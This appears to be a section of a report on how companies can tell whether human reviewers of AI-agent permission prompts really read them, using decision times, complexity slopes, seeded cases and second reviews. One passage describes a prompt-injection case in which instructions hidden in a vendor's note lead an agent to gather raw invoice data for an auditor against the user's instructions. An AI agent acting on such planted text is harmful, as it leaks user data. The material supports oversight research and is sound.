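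*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking at how review times change. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A reviewer who has gradually stopped reading would show this pattern, but so would one who has learned to recognise routine commands. If people already approve 97% of requests, the approval rate can hardly rise, so it will look constant in both cases.

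The other warning sign is that review time does not rise with the complexity of the agent's actions. This sign is more useful because it compares a reviewer's times on simple and complex requests. Someone who habitually leaves prompts open will be slow on both, so the habit won't look like extra care over the complex ones. But a reviewer who reads long requests slowly without understanding them would not show this sign.

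### What to record

To use any of these signs well, a company needs to know about the case as well as the reviewer's response. The software should work out the features of the case before anyone reviews it. If people rated complexity afterwards, they might call a request complex because it took a long time, and time would then seem to rise with complexity regardless of what the reviewer did.

| Record | Reason |
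| --- | --- |
| Length of the request and of any script it runs | Gives an estimate of reading time, so that reading does not look like caution |
| Novelty to this reviewer | Familiar requests tend to have a higher drift rate and a starting point closer to "approve" |
| Reversibility | Indicates how much evidence the reviewer should require |
| Number of systems the action touches | Helps to estimate difficulty, and so the drift rate |
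| Active time | Removes much of the waiting from non-decision time |
| Evidence opened | Shows what the reviewer could have based the decision on |
| Edits and rejections | Help to distinguish low caution from a strong expectation that requests are safe |
| Position in the session | Shows whether reviewers change as approvals pile up |

Practitioners' accounts support this choice of features. Salerno and colleagues found that permission decisions depend on an action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, how familiar the person is with the agent, and the environment the agent runs in. To record reversibility, a company could use the twelve classes of action in the financial proposal, which range from reading data, through drafting a memo, which is fully reversible, to moving funds, which is not.

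Each request's position in the session matters because requests often come in bursts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems ask for approval as the agent works. They note that a single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of prompts. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of the first few prompts and 3 seconds on the fortieth, the average time won't show the change.

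To measure active time, the log should record a timestamp for each event, such as displaying the request, switching windows, opening a file and answering. An analyst can then count time spent checking something in another window and exclude time spent on unrelated work. None of the four clocks described earlier does this. The log still won't show that a colleague was talking to the reviewer while the request was on the screen.

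The total delay in dealing with an agent's misbehaviour is worth recording because it indicates how long the agent could have continued to do damage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report this delay, which is the sum of the time until an automated monitor flags the misbehaviour, the time until a person reviews the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and the agent's run ended 2.5 hours after that. A shorter delay is better because it limits the damage, but it indicates little about how carefully the person reviewed the flag.

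Much of the checking happens away from the review page. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities from most to least time-consuming. Running the code or otherwise trying it out rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell by 0.81 places. A manager who counted only comments and time on the review page might think that people scrutinised AI-written code less, when they had moved some of their effort to testing it. The ranks are relative, though, so they don't show whether people spent more time on testing in total.

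The log should also record what the approval screen showed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note led the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all looked fine, so reviewers needed to know how the agent had made the file.

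| What reviewers saw | Median time | Violating requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% |

As reviewers got more information, they took longer and made fewer mistakes. But when they got the same information in a clearer form, they were faster and probably more accurate, as one would expect if clarity raised the drift rate. A company that improves its prompts could therefore see decision times fall while decisions get better.

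The evidence that the clearer form improved decisions is weaker than the evidence that it made them faster. After adjustment, the form reduced approvals of violating requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

### A floor for reading time

Decision time is most informative when it is too short for what the reviewer was supposed to do. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that rate, a 300-word request takes about 75 seconds to read. Someone who approves it after 2 seconds, enough time for about eight words, can't have read it all unless they had already seen the text elsewhere.

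The average would be a bad cut-off, because many people read faster. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so they need 60 to 103 seconds for the same request. A company that flagged every approval under 75 seconds would flag some people who had read every word. A safer cut-off would be based on a speed that nobody can reach with good understanding. Brysbaert cites research showing that reading more than 1,000 words a minute is impossible without severe loss of understanding, which would put the cut-off at 18 seconds. These speeds are for prose, and people probably read code more slowly.

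An approval after five minutes clears any of these floors, but doesn't prove that the reviewer read the request.

Decision times can show that reviewers did very little if they are shorter than any real review could be. ProPublica reported that in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to former employees, a computer found mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and doctors then signed the rejections in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, regardless of how difficult the case is.

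Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It describes the system as simple software that checks whether billing codes match for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and says clinicians can resubmit a rejected claim with an updated code. A second might be enough to compare two codes, but it is far too little for a doctor to judge whether a particular patient needed the test. The minimum time for a review therefore depends on what the reviewer has to examine, which can't be determined from the log.

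Experts often have good reason to read selectively. Suppose 280 of the 300 words are a standard template that an engineer has seen a hundred times. The engineer needs to read only the 20 new words, which takes about 5 seconds. A company could allow for this by counting only the text new to the reviewer.

But experts can also be wrong about what they can skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, quotes one who complained that seniors were "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Decision time alone won't show whether an expert skipped the right parts. The company would have to test this, for example by planting a problem in a part that experts usually skip.

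For some requests, a minimum reading time based on the prompt's length is much too low. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. An average reader can read the two-word command in half a second, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. In the invoice case, the missing evidence was in the agent's earlier steps. The minimum should therefore include the time needed to read any script or history that the decision depends on, and the log should show whether the reviewer opened it.

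Better evidence supports a minimum time for colonoscopy. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the instrument, and professional societies recommend spending at least 6 minutes on withdrawal, not counting time spent removing growths, according to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. Each extra minute was associated with a 3.6% increase in the rate at which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors who met the minimum also had fewer patients who developed cancer between examinations.

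Even here, time is only a moderate guide. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* reports a score of 0.701, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so if you picked one examination that found an adenoma and one that didn't, the first would have been longer about 70% of the time. *Polyp detection rate in transverse and sigmoid colon significantly increases* notes that studies conflict and that technique may matter more than time. Some doctors also inspect carefully on the way in and need less time on the way out. Similarly, a reviewer who watched the agent work may need little time when the request arrives.

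### Whether time rises with complexity

To test whether a reviewer adjusts to the case, a company can fit a line for each reviewer:

log(active time) = constant + slope × complexity + noise.

The table shows hypothetical times, in seconds, for requests at five levels of complexity. The requests are 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 words long. The third reviewer reads every word at 238 words a minute but doesn't evaluate any of it.

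| Reviewer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same time on everything | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Adjusts to the request | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 19 |
| Reads without evaluating | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 81 | 31 |

A manager who compared average times would prefer a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on every request to one who spends longer on more complex requests, even though 30 seconds is longer than a simple request needs and perhaps too short for a complex one. When the natural logarithm of time is plotted against complexity level, the slope is zero for the first reviewer and 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for the second, whose time doubles at each level.

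The drift-diffusion model helps explain why a flat slope of decision time against request difficulty is a bad sign. A reviewer who gets no evidence from the requests has a drift rate of zero on all of them, so their decision times can't depend on difficulty. A low average decision time is much more ambiguous, because a good reviewer with mostly simple requests will also have one.

A rising slope is less reassuring. The reviewer who reads without evaluating also has a slope of 0.69, simply because the complex requests are longer. The company can reduce this problem by adding length to the equation:

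log(active time) = constant + slope × complexity + length effect × log(words) + noise.

The slope then measures how much more time the reviewer spends on a more complex request of the same length. This works only if some short requests are complex and some long ones are simple. In the table, length and complexity are perfectly correlated, so no calculation could separate their effects on decision time.

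Even after this correction, hasty reviewers should have a rising slope. The hasty reviewer in the earlier example took 2.4 times as long on hard cases as on easy ones. A careful reviewer can also have a flat slope if they are expert enough to find none of the requests hard, if the complexity score doesn't capture what makes requests hard, or if they give up on the most complex requests but take care over the rest.

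The test requires a record of the time reviewers spend actively reviewing. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research that found only a weak correlation between the size of a code change and the time until someone merged it. Most of that time may be waiting, which would hide any tendency for reviewers to spend longer on bigger changes.

Every approval contributes to the slope, so it doesn't take long to estimate. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so times often vary by a factor of nearly three in either direction. After 100 requests spread evenly over the five levels, the estimated slope would have a margin of error of about ±0.14, small enough to distinguish a slope of zero from one of 0.69. If most requests were at the same level, the estimate would be much less precise.

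### Seeded cases and second reviews

A company can plant problems to measure whether reviewers catch them. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for AI companies and cite two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. The financial proposal includes a similar test, where the software would block the planted action before it could do harm.

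Unfortunately, a few seeded cases reveal little about any one reviewer. If a reviewer catches a share p of n seeded cases, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 80 out of 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points. For 8 out of 10, it would be 25 points, which would put the upper limit above 100%. The table therefore uses the Wilson interval, a standard method that works better for small samples.

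| Seeded cases | Caught | Plausible detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

After 10 cases, the company couldn't tell whether the reviewer misses half of all problems or one in twenty. Even a perfect score would leave much uncertain, because a reviewer who misses a quarter of problems will still catch 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

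The same difficulty arises in tests of AI systems that review scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system found 40.7% of 177 planted errors, with a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points. The margin was wider for individual types of error, between 10 and 19 points. A company that wants to know which kinds of request a reviewer gets wrong will soon have the same problem.

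If a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and 1% are seeded, collecting 100 seeded cases takes 200 working days. Twenty reviewers would collect that many in ten days, but the result would be the team's detection rate, not each reviewer's. A team rate of 80% could mean that every reviewer misses one seeded case in five, or that sixteen catch them all and four approve requests without looking.

Seeding more often would be faster, but it would change what the company is measuring. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, seeding 1% of requests makes harmful ones about eleven times as common. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so reviewers will probably do better during the test than they would without it. That may be a reason to keep seeding permanently.

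The company also needs to know how difficult the seeded cases are, which it can estimate by trying them on other reviewers first. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, almost every system found more blatant errors than subtle ones on average. A reviewer who catches 90% of blatant problems may catch few subtle ones.

Seeded cases may also differ in kind from real problems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. None of the systems found seven of the errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Similarly, a company that plants only dangerous commands would not learn whether reviewers notice when a plan leaves out a backup.

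A company can have a second person review a random sample of approvals of real requests without seeing the first answer. These reviews identify some of the mistakes, which the statistical models need and an ordinary log doesn't record. If the company also samples rejections, the reviews show how often reviewers reject harmless requests.

Because harmful requests are rare, a random sample will contain very few. If second reviewers find nothing wrong with 500 approvals, the true share of bad approvals could still be as high as 0.6%, since at that rate a sample of 500 would contain none about 5% of the time. The company can find more bad approvals by sampling irreversible actions more heavily, and can adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate. It will still miss problems that both reviewers overlook, such as an omission neither thinks to look for.

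Seeded cases can also show whether response time is worth using at all. The calculation at the start relied on a guess about how often careless reviewers are slow, which a company can instead estimate from the seeded cases its own reviewers miss. Suppose a team misses 40 hard seeded cases. If 28 of those answers were slow, a slow approval is poor evidence of care. If only 4 were, slowness is much more informative. The estimate is only approximate, because careful people also miss things.

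### Waiting, recognition and surveillance

Reviewers who know about a minimum time can open a request, answer a few emails and then approve it. Honest reviewers may also make up their minds before the time is up, as Chen and Krajbich's participants seemed to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that measures like these are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

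Targets can also push people to hurry. According to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for deciding whether to authorise an expensive procedure or medicine in advance. Medical directors complained that this was too little time to do the cases well. A company that starts timing approvals to encourage care may later be tempted to use the same data to cut costs.

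The slope of decision time against complexity is somewhat harder to fake than the average time, because the reviewer has to notice which requests are complex and wait longer on them. But a reviewer could see a request's length at a glance and wait in proportion to it. Reviewers can also open files without reading them. To catch a deliberately planted problem without rejecting many harmless requests, they have to recognise the problem.

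Decision times are therefore more useful for choosing which approvals to check again than for scoring people. For example, the company could send a second reviewer every approval made in less time than it takes to read the material, along with a random sample of the rest. Reviewers would then gain little by waiting before they approve, since a slow approval could still be in the sample.

Seeded cases take relatively little reviewing time if they make up 1% of requests, but someone has to write convincing ones and keep them from taking effect. If reviewers recognise them, the measured detection rate will be too high. Suppose a reviewer recognises half of the seeded cases as tests and catches all of those, but catches only 40% of the others. The measured rate is 70%, but the rate for real problems may be 40%. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real detection, because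 people behave differently when they suspect a test. Copying real incidents and varying the details should make the cases harder to recognise as tests.

This record is also a form of workplace surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that employers could reuse the data for performance evaluation, and the financial proposal calls for labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. A company can limit the intrusion, for example by recording that a reviewer opened the relevant script without capturing the rest of their screen. It could also report only team results to managers. But the slope test needs a separate line for each reviewer, and a team average could hide a reviewer who approves everything unread. Someone would still need access to individual records, and reviewers should know in advance who will have that access and how they may use the records.
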